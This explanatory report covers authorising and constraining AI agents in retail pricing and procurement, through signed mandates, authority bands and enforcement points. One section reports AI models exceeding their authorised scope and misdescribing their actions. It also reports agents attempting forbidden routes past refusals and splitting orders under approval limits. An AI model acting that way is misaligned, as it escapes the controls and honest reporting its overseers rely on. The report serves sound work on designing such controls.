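The signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The head of purchasing signs with a private key that she keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the result. If somebody later changes $5,000 to $50,000, the check fails. The check confirms that the holder of the private key signed exactly these fields, but not that she was entitled to grant them. If she may commit only $50,000 herself, a mandate she signs for $80,000 orders could pass the check and still be invalid. The retailer therefore needs to keep a register of who may grant what authority, so that the verifying system can consult it.

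The agent field should identify more than a company or product. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes identifying the agent by its key pair, a fingerprint of its deployment, and its model and version. A new model version would then need a new mandate. This is inconvenient when providers update their models often, but the grantor approved a particular system, and the new version may behave differently.

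Racioppi gives each permission one of three labels: the action can proceed automatically, needs a person's confirmation, or is forbidden. The document granting authority then records both what the agent may do and which actions the grantor wanted a person to confirm.

Speed causes the most trouble with revocation. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) requires the receiving system to query the mandate's revocation address, if it has one, and to refuse the request if it cannot get an answer. Exceptions are possible for lower-risk mandates. Querying for each action keeps the revocation information current, but an outage at the revocation service could stop all pricing.

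Racioppi instead has the enforcement point refuse requests once its revocation information is older than a set limit. In an illustrative case with a 30-second limit, the pricing agent could make 300 changes after the retailer withdraws its mandate. Some delay will remain in any design. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu note that a principal can revoke authority while an agent is using it. They recommend that rules for delegated authority cover such cases, including whether actions already under way may finish.

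### How a receiving system checks a mandate

At 02:14 on Tuesday, the supplier's ordering system receives an order for 150 kettles at $28 each, $4,200 in all, together with the mandate (illustrative). Its checks could follow this sequence, which is adapted from Kroehl's draft:

1. It obtains the grantor's public key from a source it trusts, verifies the signature and confirms that the signer may issue such a mandate.
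2. It confirms that the required fields are present and in the right form.
3. It checks the time against the validity period and asks whether the grantor has revoked the mandate.
4. It sends the agent a fresh random number, and the agent signs it together with the supplier's name and the mandate's identifier.
5. It compares the order with the permitted actions and limits, and refuses it if any required limit fails or cannot be evaluated.

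The fourth step prevents a thief who copied the mandate from using it like a stolen access token, because the thief does not have the agent's private key and cannot sign the random number. The signed response includes the supplier's name and works only once, so nobody can use it with another supplier or replay it later.

The first step, checking the mandate's signature, is only as reliable as the source of the key. A valid signature is good evidence that the retailer signed the mandate if the retailer gave the supplier its public key when they signed their contract, but it proves almost nothing if the agent supplies both the mandate and the key. This resembles Diplock's rule that an agent cannot establish its authority by claiming to have it.

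An order that passes all five checks is within the limits the grantor signed and comes from software that controls the named key. It may still be a bad order, and somebody may have manipulated the agent into placing it. In the shirt case, however, if the mandate had listed only searching, the fifth check alone would have led the retailer to refuse the purchase, whatever access the agent's token allowed.

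For the pricing agent, the receiving system is the retailer's own enforcement point. It can verify the signature and the agent's key once, when a session opens, rather than ten times a second. For each price change, it then needs to check only the time, the revocation information and the limits.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents can give part of their work to other agents. Suppose the procurement agent passes kitchen goods to one sub-agent, which passes kettles to another:

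| Grant | From | To | Limit per order | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of purchasing | Procurement agent | $5,000 | Friday 18:00 |
| 2 | Procurement agent | Kitchenware agent | $2,000 | Thursday 18:00 |
| 3 | Kitchenware agent | Kettle agent | $500 | Wednesday 18:00 |

*Illustrative.*

The kettle agent presents all three grants with its order. The supplier verifies each signature and confirms that no grant is broader than the one above it. An order for $450 passes. An order for $800 fails because it exceeds the $500 limit, even though the procurement agent could have placed it. If the kitchenware agent had written $3,000 into the kettle agent's grant, it would have tried to grant more authority than it had. The supplier should then reject the kettle agent's grant altogether, even for a $450 order.

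Racioppi states the rule in terms of sets. Let Σ be the actions that the parent mandate permits, Γ the conditions attached to it and V its period of validity, with a prime for the same fields in the sub-mandate. The sub-mandate is valid only if

**Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and V′ ⊆ V.**

A sub-agent's mandate can allow only actions that the parent mandate allows, and only within the parent's validity period. It must keep all of the parent's conditions and may add more, because each extra condition narrows what the sub-agent may do. If the parent mandate requires a person to confirm an action, every mandate below it must require that too.

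This lets the head of purchasing delegate without knowing every sub-agent. The kettle agent cannot use the chain to place a single order above $5,000. She can also limit the length of the chain. In Kroehl's draft, the kettle agent's grant would be valid only if her mandate allowed a delegation depth of two.

Rate limits are harder to compare than price limits. If the parent may place 10 orders an hour, a sub-agent limited to 60 orders a day could exceed that rate by placing all 60 in one hour, even though its limit averages only 2.5 an hour. Kroehl's default is to reject a sub-mandate whose rate limit covers a different length of time, which excludes some harmless grants but keeps the comparison simple.

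A more serious gap appears when one agent creates several sub-agents. Suppose the procurement agent may spend $20,000 a week in total and gives each of five sub-agents a weekly limit of $20,000. Together the sub-agents could spend $100,000 a week, but comparing each grant with its parent cannot detect this because no single grant is broader than its parent. The retailer needs a shared balance that every order reduces. Suppliers cannot maintain this balance separately because each sees only its own orders. Racioppi lists the interaction between spending quotas and delegation as an open question in his design.

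### What the current proposals can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is probably the best-known attempt to use signed mandates in commerce. Google introduced it in September 2025 and described two ways for a user to approve a purchase. With a cart mandate, the user signs the exact items and price. With an intent mandate, the user signs conditions in advance and the agent buys later without her being present. The other three proposals in the table come from individual authors. Two are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The second Internet-Draft is *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026).

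| Proposal | What its records could prove | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Which limits the user approved, and what information each participant in the payment received | Published protocol |
| Mandato | Which signed mandate the system applied to each tool call, and why it allowed, held or refused the call | System under construction, with no results yet |
| AAE | That an independent checker reaches the same verdict on the same mandate and transaction | Individual Internet-Draft, expires 10 March 2027 |
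| Delegation Receipt Protocol | What the user signed before the agent started, and a fingerprint of the operator's instructions at that time | Individual Internet-Draft, due to expire 22 November 2026 |

AP2 covers only payments, so it is of limited use to the procurement agent. A retailer that buys on 30 days' credit is committed when the supplier accepts the order, a month before any payment. Luitel adds that AP2 does not specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep evidence or how anyone retrieves it.

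Mandato covers a wider range of actions because it places an enforcement point between the agent and all of its tools. The tools accept connections only from that point, so the agent cannot bypass it unless somebody leaves another route open. No language model takes part in deciding whether to allow an action. Racioppi models the mandate on the Italian civil code's contract of the same name, and includes ratification, in which a principal approves an action after the system has held or refused it. Ratification adds a new entry to the log and leaves the old one in place. Racioppi acknowledges that treating a signed file as a legal act of delegation is not settled doctrine.

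Racioppi's abstract gives an evaluation plan but no results. For automatic decisions, Mandato should add no more than 5% of the median tool's running time in 95% of calls, and every call that reaches a tool should have a log record even when parts of the system fail. These tests are sensible, but until somebody runs them, Mandato is evidence of a coherent design, not of speed or reliability.

Kroehl's draft is the most exact about how to reach a verdict. An auditor with the mandate and the transaction can recompute the decision and should get a byte-for-byte identical result. The calculation must therefore leave out clocks, counters and accumulated spending, so it cannot show whether an order took the agent over a weekly total. A separate part of the mandate can hold rate limits, but the receiving system has to keep its own count for them. Kroehl says the format derives from a system in production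 since March 2026, which suggests it works for at least one deployment.

Nelson is mainly concerned with the company that operates the agent. If the retailer rents its pricing agent from a software vendor, the vendor could change the agent's instructions without telling anyone. Under Nelson's protocol, the user signs a receipt containing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the instructions, and a public log records the receipt before the agent may act. Nelson's claim that any departure from the instructions is then provable from the log seems too strong, because the hash only shows whether a given text matches the one the user approved. Someone still has to establish which text the agent received. An optional feature ties the receipt to a measurement made inside protected hardware, which would help if the vendor runs the agent there.

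None of the four is an IETF standard, and the IETF does not necessarily endorse what an Internet-Draft contains. The two drafts come from people whose companies work on such products, and Nelson's draft links to a hosted service. A retailer could adopt any of these formats internally now. To use one with suppliers, it would need them to accept the same format. Otherwise, it would have to keep checking its agents' orders itself before sending them.

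### What legislation and standards cover so far

The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would give delegation to AI agents a basis in US federal law. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The official record is of the bill as introduced, so its provisions are still proposals (US Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require covered online platforms to let users delegate their access to registered agents. Those agents would owe users duties similar to a trustee's, and the FTC would run the register. According to Luitel, an agent's authority would have to be transparent, documented, limited and revocable, and the agent would generally have to keep real-time records of its actions. The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify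 or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But it would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of every company involved, and that evidence is missing in the shirt dispute.

The bill would probably give the invented retailer little direct help, because it is about individuals using agents on large platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* reports that the June draft set the threshold at 50 million US customers or subscribers, which a kettle supplier's ordering system is unlikely to meet. Any standards that NIST produced could still be useful to firms outside the bill's scope.

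In its draft concept paper of February 2026, NIST asks how agents can show that they have authority, how to trace that authority to a person, and how to keep records that others can verify. NIST was still reviewing comments when Luitel wrote in August. Its proposed first effort covers agents operating inside organisations that control both the agents and the systems they use, and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The pricing agent fits that scope well because it writes to the retailer's own database. The procurement agent fits it only until its order leaves the retailer, when the supplier has to decide whether to trust a mandate from another company's system.

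## Authority bands: limits a machine can decide

The signature on a mandate shows who granted an authority, but a program can apply that authority only if its limits are precise enough to evaluate. A program can evaluate "place no order above $10,000" but not "order sensibly". An authority band is a set of such limits on the amounts, prices, counterparties and rates within which an agent may act alone, with rules for what lies outside them.

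Formally, a band is a function with three inputs and three possible results:

**band(action, state, time) → allow, escalate or refuse**

The action is the tool call the agent proposes, such as setting a kettle's price to $23.50. The state is the enforcement point's records relevant to the decision, such as costs, approved suppliers and orders already placed. The time comes from the enforcement point's own clock. The agent's explanation is not an input, so a price of $19.00 gets the same verdict whatever reasons the agent gives.

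Escalation and refusal differ in who can overrule the verdict. A reviewer may approve an escalated action, but a refused action can go ahead only if someone with the power to change the band changes it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) makes the same distinction in AgentBound, a proposed framework for controlling agents in which a reviewer's approval never widens the agent's authority. The paper gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below that amount may still need a manager's approval or fall in a period when the firm pays no refunds.

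Most bands contain several limits, which can give different verdicts on the same action. AgentBound applies the most restrictive verdict, and the same rule works here. The retailer can then write and test each limit separately, because adding a limit never permits an action that another limit forbids.

Racioppi's Mandato design accepts only a few kinds of test on a tool call: whether a value equals another, belongs to a list, lies in a numeric range, starts with certain characters, or is present at all. It leaves out general programming so that every test finishes quickly and takes one line to explain. Some limits a firm wants will not fit this language. Racioppi plans to count those cases in trials and extend the language only where they justify it.

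### Six kinds of limit and the data they need

| Limit | Example (illustrative) | Data needed | How fresh the data must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | No price below cost plus 10% | The proposed price and the current cost | Updated whenever the cost changes |
| Cumulative | No more than $40,000 of orders in seven days | Every order already placed or on hold | Complete up to the previous order |
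| Rate | No more than 600 price changes in 60 seconds | The times of recent changes | Complete up to the previous change |
| Counterparty | Only suppliers on the approved list | The supplier's identifier and the list | Updated within minutes of a supplier's removal |
| Purpose | Orders only to restock | A declared purpose and a stock record to compare it with | As recent as the last sale or delivery |
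| Expiry | No action after Friday 18:00 | A clock that the agent cannot set | Accurate to within a second or so |

A per-action limit with a fixed amount can be checked from the tool call alone, but a limit based on cost also requires an accurate cost figure. In an illustrative case, the price floor is 10% above cost, and a product's cost rose yesterday from $18.20 to $20.00. If the enforcement point loads new costs only once a week, it will keep using a floor of $20.02 when the correct floor is $22.00. A manager who approves a price of $20.50 will expect to earn about 13% over cost but will earn 2.5%.

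The band should therefore set a maximum age for each figure and treat anything older as missing. The right response to a missing figure depends on the agent. If the pricing agent's cost data go missing, escalating every change would send a reviewer 600 requests a minute, so refusing the changes is better. The procurement agent places only six orders an hour, so a person can review them.

Cumulative and rate limits depend on what the agent has just done, so the data needed to check them go out of date with every action. A count that updates once a minute could miss 600 price changes. If the limit applies to each clock minute, a fast agent could also make 600 changes in the last second of one minute and 600 more in the first second of the next. A rolling window, which covers the 60 seconds before each proposed change, prevents this.

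A counterparty limit should identify firms by something harder to imitate than a name, such as a company registration number together with a bank account. Otherwise an agent could place an order with a firm whose name differs by one letter from an approved supplier's.

Purpose is the hardest of these to check. In Racioppi's design, it is a declared text that the system copies into every log record. This helps an auditor, but it shows only that somebody wrote "restocking". The retailer can test this purpose by accepting it only when its own records show stock below the reorder level. Some purposes have no such test, and a later section covers those.

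### A price band for one kettle

Suppose the retailer pays $18.20 for a basic kettle. The category manager has set a reference price of $25.00 and a free range of $23.00 to $27.00, within which the agent may choose any price. The floor is cost plus 10%, or $20.02.

| Proposed price | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below $20.02 | Refuse | $19.00 |
| $20.02 to $22.99 | Escalate | $21.50 |
| $23.00 to $27.00 | Allow | $23.50 |
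| Above $27.00 | Escalate | $29.00 |

*Illustrative.*

If a rival starts selling the kettle at $21.50, the agent can cut the price to $23.00 without waiting for the manager and request $21.50 at the same time. If nobody answers before the request expires, the price stays at $23.00.

The floor moves with the cost, while the free range stays the same until the manager changes it. If the cost rises to $21.50, the floor becomes $23.65. A price of $23.50 is then inside the free range but below the floor. The most restrictive verdict applies, so the enforcement point refuses the price even though the manager has not updated the range.

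### How permitted cuts add up

A limit on the size of each change is simpler to set up, but it doesn't limit how far a price can fall over repeated cuts. Suppose the retailer let the agent move any price by up to 8% from the last one. Nobody would have to set a reference price for every product, and a misplaced decimal point could not turn $25.00 into $2.50. But the agent set the last price itself, so each permitted cut lowers the starting point for the next.

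| Successive 8% cuts | Price | Verdict under the 8% rule | Verdict under the fixed band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23.00 | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | $21.16 | Allow | Escalate |
| 3 | $19.47 | Allow | Refuse |
| 4 | $17.91 | Allow | Refuse |
| 10 | $10.86 | Allow | Refuse |

*Illustrative.*

After *n* cuts of 8%, the price is $25.00 × 0.92ⁿ. The fourth cut takes it below what the retailer paid for the kettle, and the tenth takes it to about $10.86. Ten cuts would take two and a half days at four changes per product per day. This can happen without a malfunction. If a rival's software undercuts every price it finds, each cut may be a reasonable response to the one before. The price can also drift upwards, and would reach $53.97 after ten rises of 8%.

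A limit on each change works well with a fixed range, because the first catches sudden jumps and the second catches drift. But the fixed range has to stay independent of the agent. If the manager resets the reference price every Monday to the previous week's average, an agent that always prices at the bottom of its range will pull the reference down by 8% a week, so the price still drifts, only more slowly. The floor would stop the fall in the third week, but no comparable limit would stop a rise. Basing the reference on something the agent does not influence, such as the supplier's recommended price or a fresh decision by the manager, is safer. The agent should also be unable to edit the reference price or the cost figures.

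### Splitting one need into several orders

Suppose the retailer has raised the procurement agent's limit from $5,000 to $10,000 per order. The agent then finds that the shop needs $27,000 of kettles. A single order would need a person's approval, but three orders of $9,000 would each go through without it.

An agent may split an order without anyone having told it to evade the limit. If the response to its first attempt states that orders above $10,000 need approval, placing smaller orders is an obvious way to complete the task. The enforcement point does not need to work out why the orders are small. It needs a rule that adds them up:

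**allow only if this order + all orders for the same product group in the past seven days ≤ $10,000; otherwise escalate**

| Order | Amount | Seven-day total including this order | Per-order rule | Cumulative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | $9,000 | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | $9,000 | $18,000 | Allow | Escalate |
| 3 | $9,000 | $27,000 | Allow | Escalate |

*Illustrative.*

The total includes orders on hold, so whoever reviews the third order sees the full $27,000. The total also has to stay correct when several orders arrive at once, which the next section covers.

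It is hard to decide which orders to add together. If the rule adds up orders by supplier, the agent can divide the purchase among three suppliers, and if it uses product codes, three similar kettles count separately. Grouping by product type across all suppliers catches both kinds of split, but it also catches ordinary repeat orders. A retailer that sells $30,000 of kitchen goods a week would have to approve most of its restocking under a $10,000 weekly limit. It could raise the limit to $35,000, but a split order of $27,000 would then pass in a quiet week. Comparing the total with forecast sales would better distinguish split orders from ordinary restocking, if the forecast is sound.

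The consultancy Thoughtworks uses the same $10,000 limit in its example of an agent that negotiates purchases, where anything larger goes to a human supervisor. It also recommends daily spending caps, which would limit splitting a large purchase within a day but not across a week.

### What human buyers do at a threshold

Public contracts offer good evidence of how people respond to limits on their authority, because many governments publish the value of each contract. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studies a Czech reform of July 2006. Before then, public bodies had to let any qualified firm compete for a contract. Afterwards, officials could choose at least five firms to invite if they expected the contract to cost less than a set amount. For construction, this was 20 million koruna, about $1 million at the time.

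The data covered more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth over $52 billion. Contracts piled up just below the threshold, though their number should change smoothly across it if the threshold had no effect on behaviour. One of two measures of the pile-up in an earlier version of the study (Palguta, 2016) compares the last 750,000 koruna below the threshold with a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the distribution. By that measure, the excess was 935% of the curve's average height for construction, 303% for services and 200% for goods.

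But some contracts would have clustered near the threshold anyway, because officials like round numbers. The preferred estimates therefore compare the same contract values before and after the reform. The number of contracts up to 250,000 koruna below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. Palguta and Pertold estimate that about 11% of all contracts awarded under the new procedure were manipulated. Manipulated contracts were also more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners.

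Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found a similar pattern in Hungary. From 2011, buyers there could avoid an open auction if they expected a contract to cost less than 25 million forints, about $90,000. In a sample of about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014, the number of contracts just below the threshold spiked only after the rule change, with a matching gap just above it. The published version, Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, also concludes that the extra discretion raised prices and led buyers to choose less productive contractors.

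Order splitting does not seem to have been the main method in Hungary. When Szucs added up all the contracts between each public body and each contractor in a year, the spike barely changed. It should have shrunk if buyers had mostly been splitting large projects. He concludes that buyers changed the size of the projects instead.

A cumulative rule would not catch that behaviour at the retailer. If the shop needs $12,000 of kettles and the agent orders $9,900 worth, the order breaks no limit and the shelves run empty a few days early. The retailer can check for this as the economists did, by comparing the distribution of order values before and after it introduces a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent placed 40 orders between $9,000 and $10,000 and 38 between $10,000 and $11,000 in the quarter before the limit, then 95 and 6 in the quarter after. The limit would then be changing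 what the agent buys.

None of this research is about software. Many of the officials may have wanted to favour a particular supplier, a motive an agent doesn't have. But some of them probably just wanted to avoid the delay and paperwork of an auction, and an agent told to complete purchases quickly has a similar incentive. The studies give a firm that uses agents good reason to look for bunching, but they don't predict how much it will find.

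Bunching is not always harmful either. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial bunching in Italian public works only in administrations run by appointed rather than elected officials. A VoxEU column about the study suggests that getting round strict rules might improve the quality of procurement as well as create room for abuse. When many orders fall just under a limit, the limit may be too low.

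### What a monitor can enforce

Some business instructions cannot be translated into a band, however much data the firm has. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why for one large class of controls, those that monitor a system's steps as they happen and stop it when the next step would break a rule. An enforcement point that applies a band is one of these monitors. Its decisions can depend on the system's history so far, but not on what the system will do later or might have done instead.

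Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". A rule has to meet three conditions:

1. Each run of the system passes or fails on its own, without comparison to other possible runs.
2. Once a history breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it. If *h* breaks the rule, so does *h* followed by any continuation.
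3. Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps, so there is a definite moment at which the monitor could object.

The rule "Never price below $20.02" meets all three conditions. A violation happens at one identifiable step, and raising the price afterwards does not undo it. "The best supplier is eventually chosen" fails the second and third. An agent that has ordered from five mediocre suppliers may still choose the best one next time, so no history is long enough to prove a violation, and the monitor never reaches a point where it should refuse.

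In Schneider's commercial example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until it has provided the service. But the monitor cannot guarantee that the customer receives the service, because it can only block actions and the seller might stop acting altogether.

A monitor cannot enforce a deadline such as "reorder within an hour of stock running low", because the passage of time breaks the rule and a monitor cannot block time. The rule still looks like a safety property, since after 61 minutes the violation is definite and permanent. Schneider noticed this exception, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built it into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. In the paper's example, a monitor can enforce "no login for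 three time units after a failed attempt", because it can block the login, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request".

They also asked whether a program can tell in advance if a rule is enforceable. A program can do this for rules that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, although the calculation may be very slow. For some richer rule languages, no program can do it in every case. This is another reason to keep the language of a band simple.

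Often the firm can replace an instruction that does not translate with a narrower one that does:

| Business instruction | Can a monitor enforce it? | Nearest rule that it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Never sell below cost plus 10% | Yes, if the cost data are current | The same rule |
| Buy only from approved suppliers | Yes | The same rule |
| After a failed delivery, wait 24 hours before reordering from that supplier | Yes | The same rule |
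| Choose the best supplier | No | Refuse an order unless three quotes are on record and this one is the cheapest |
| Keep kettles in stock | No | Refuse any order that would use money reserved for kettles |
| Reorder within an hour of low stock | No, but it can detect a missed deadline | Refuse other orders until the agent has reordered |

The replacement rules don't fully capture the originals. The cheapest of three quotes may come from a supplier whose kettles leak, and an agent can reserve money for kettles without buying any. Schneider observes that a stricter rule always enforces the one it replaces, but may also forbid harmless actions. A rule that forbids every action would satisfy any safety property, but the agent could then do nothing for the retailer.

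The theorem applies to components that can only watch and block. If the retailer adds a simple program that reorders kettles whenever stock falls below 50, that program can act, so it can do more to keep the shelves full, but it also needs its own band.

Even an enforceable rule protects the firm only if it covers every way of doing the forbidden thing. Schneider makes this point about a rule against sending messages, where a system may have some obvious ways to send one and others hidden deep inside it. Likewise, an agent that can issue discount codes could leave the kettle's price at $23.00 and offer $5.00 off, so customers pay $18.00. The floor should apply to what the customer pays after every discount the agent can grant.

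### How wide the band should be

Widening the band sends fewer actions to people but lets the agent do more damage before anything stops it. Suppose every product in the pricing agent's catalogue is like the kettle, with a reference price of $25.00. Each review takes 30 seconds, and reviewers cost $30 an hour. Once every 100 hours, a faulty data feed pushes every price to the bottom of the free range, and each wrong price leads to one sale. The loss on each sale is the reference price minus the lowest price in the free range.

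| Free range | Changes escalated | Reviewers needed | Review cost per hour | Total cost per hour if stopping takes 10 minutes | Total cost per hour if stopping takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 to $26 | 10% | 30 | $900 | $960 | $906 |
| $23 to $27 | 1% | 3 | $90 | $210 | $102 |
| $21 to $29 | 0.1% | 0.3 | $9 | $249 | $33 |

*Illustrative. Total cost is review cost plus the average loss from faults.*

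If the retailer takes ten minutes to respond, the middle range is cheapest, because the narrow range costs too much in reviewers and the wide range allows too large a loss from each fault. The widest range becomes the cheapest if the retailer can stop the agent within a minute. The right width therefore depends on how fast the retailer can detect a fault and stop the agent.

The table probably overstates the benefit of narrow bands, because it assumes that reviewers catch every bad price they see. Thirty people who approve kettle prices all day may do no better than the overloaded code reviewers that He and colleagues studied. A faulty feed can also push hundreds of prices a minute outside a narrow band, so reviewers get the most requests when prices are most likely to be wrong. The retailer should cap the review queue and refuse further requests once it is full.

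Economists who study delegation disagree about how tight controls should be, partly because they consider different causes of waste. As Palguta summarises the research, one line of theory recommends stricter rules where officials want something different from the public, while other work argues that tight control can do harm where the waste is unintentional. An agent's mistakes may be of either kind. A retailer has reason to tighten control if its agent keeps placing orders just under a limit, but when the agent mostly makes ordinary forecasting errors, more approvals may add delay without improving the orders.

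Szucs estimated through simulations that the best limit for the Hungarian threshold was around 6 million forints, less than a quarter of the actual 25 million. In his model, buyers below the limit gain discretion, which raises prices and brings in less productive contractors. But the buyers with the least efficient contracts also shrink them to fit under the limit, so less money goes to bad deals. Below about 15 million forints, the second effect is larger and average productivity rises. These figures depend on the model and on Hungarian conditions, so a retailer can't use them to choose its own limit. They do show that a firm can estimate a sensible limit from records of prices and suppliers instead of picking a round number.

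The retailer could first test a proposed band on last quarter's prices, which managers set. If 12% of those prices would have fallen outside the free range, the band is probably too narrow for that product. The retailer can then adjust the width based on reviewers' decisions. When reviewers approve nearly all requests of one kind, the range can usually grow, but somebody should first re-examine a sample carefully, because tired reviewers also approve nearly everything.

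The width of a band should depend on the action. A wrong price on a slow-selling kettle may cost a few dollars before the next change corrects it, so the pricing agent can have a fairly wide range on such products. The retailer should set a narrower range for a product that sells hundreds of units an hour, and a still narrower one for orders that the supplier will not take back.

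## Checking each action before it takes effect

An authority band limits an agent only if some component checks every action against it. The retailer could write the kettle's floor of $20.02 into the pricing agent's instructions and rely on the agent to do the checking. This would cost almost nothing, add no delay and probably work most of the time, but the agent would still be able to set a price of $19.00.

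### Why an instruction is not a limit

An instruction in a prompt is text that the model reads along with competitors' prices, tool results and the rest of its input. It makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but it can't stop a tool call that the model has already written. If the model writes a call with a price of $19.00, which is below the floor, software outside the agent can compare the two numbers and block the call.

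Better models have not removed this problem. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

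The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to balance that persistence against staying in scope. The two may well conflict, since an agent that has learned to get past obstacles might treat a pricing system's refusal as another obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute found in simulations that an earlier release, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes kept attacking targets after being explicitly told they were out of scope (Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

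Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The retailer's pricing agent makes 864,000 changes a day, so even if Astra stayed in scope far more often and broke its instructions only once in 100,000 changes, it would still do so about nine times a day (illustrative).

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page file of written rules with a gate outside the agent. Three coding agents, with their usual permission prompts turned off, worked on small programs that contained temptations, such as a forbidden route to a service when the approved route refused the request. Agents tried something forbidden in five of the 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven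 of the 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules.

These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file changed what the agents tried to do. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file were also never tested on the service without the gate. The evidence for the gate is better because the gate's log records what it blocked, but that evidence comes from only five steps, all by the same agent.

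The rules file also had a side effect. It told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which are unique numbers that stop software from carrying out the same request twice. One agent, Codex CLI, added the keys when the tasks had not asked for them, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores fell only slightly.

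### What makes an enforcement point sound

An enforcement point has to meet three conditions:

1. Every route to the action passes through it.
2. The agent holds no credentials that would let it act without the enforcement point.
3. If the enforcement point fails or cannot decide, the action does not happen.

American brokers have to put comparable checks in front of automated stock orders, under rules that the next section describes.

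Credentials are easily left where agents can find them. PocketOS's agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. In Dhuri's experiment, the test software accidentally left four AI vendors' access keys where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four when it listed its settings. No agent used another vendor's key, but the gate would have been little protection if one of those keys had given access to the service behind it.

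Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a stricter arrangement. A gateway decides whether to allow an action, and a separate component, the effector, carries it out. Only the effector holds the credentials. Before it changes anything, it must send a record to a third component, the recorder, and receive a signed acknowledgement. Rhodes and Kang prove that no change can go unrecorded, provided the credentials never leak and the recorder's signing key stays safe.

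In Faramesh, a system from a company of the same name, the tool rejects any request that lacks a signed permission. The system's enforcement point issues this permission when it allows an action, and the permission expires and is valid only for that exact action. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, reports no successes in 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly, 10,000 through different client software and 10,000 that reused an old permission for a new action.

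Another of Fatmi's figures is harder to reconcile with this. The paper reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, counting an execution attempt as covered unless it resulted in an action running without a valid permission. Fatmi attributes the remaining 0.07% to faults and malformed requests introduced on purpose during the test. By the paper's definition, though, seven attempts in 10,000 resulted in actions running without a valid permission, which would be about 600 a day for the pricing agent. A retailer should ask for an explanation before relying on the claim that nothing can bypass the system.

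Whether the system refuses actions when the check fails also needs to be tested. In Fatmi's 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop, the system refused or held every action. This is usually the right behaviour for the retailer too, but if the enforcement point goes down while a wrong price is live, the agent cannot correct that price. Staff therefore need a separate way to restore the last approved price. It should do only that, and the agent should have no access to it.

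### One price change, step by step

Suppose a rival has cut its price and the pricing agent proposes to move the kettle from $25.00 to $23.50. The enforcement point could handle the request like this (all figures illustrative):

1. **Identify the agent.** The enforcement point confirms that the request belongs to the session that the agent opened with its key.
2. **Verify the mandate.** It confirms that the mandate, whose signature it checked when the session opened, has not expired and that its revocation information is recent.
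3. **Put the request in standard form.** "23.5", "$23.50" and "2350 cents" all become the same value, so a rule cannot miss a price because of how the agent wrote it.
4. **Read the state.** The kettle's cost is $18.20, its free range is $23.00 to $27.00, and the agent has made 412 changes in the past 60 seconds.
5. **Evaluate the band.** The price is above the floor of $20.02 and inside the free range, so the verdict is to allow it.
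6. **Reserve what the action will use up.** The count of recent changes rises to 413 out of 600. For a purchase order, this step would deduct the order's value from the budget.
7. **Record the decision.** The record includes the mandate, the version of the rules and the figures used.
8. **Execute, then record the result.** The enforcement point writes $23.50 to the price database and notes that the write succeeded.

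The software records the decision before changing the price because it may crash between the two steps. If it recorded the decision afterwards, a crash could leave a live price that nobody can explain. If the decision is already recorded, a crash leaves an approved change with no recorded result, and the retailer can look up the current price to find out whether the change went through.

The state may also change between steps 4 and 8. A rise in the kettle's cost, for example, could lift the floor above the approved price. Faramesh deals with this by including the rule version and a fingerprint of the state in each permission. In Fatmi's test, none of 50,000 attempts to use an outdated version succeeded. The retailer would have to choose carefully what the fingerprint covers. If it covered the count of recent changes, which updates ten times a second, the system would keep rejecting valid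 permissions. For the price floor, it would only need to cover the cost, the range and the rule version, because step 6 already protects the count.

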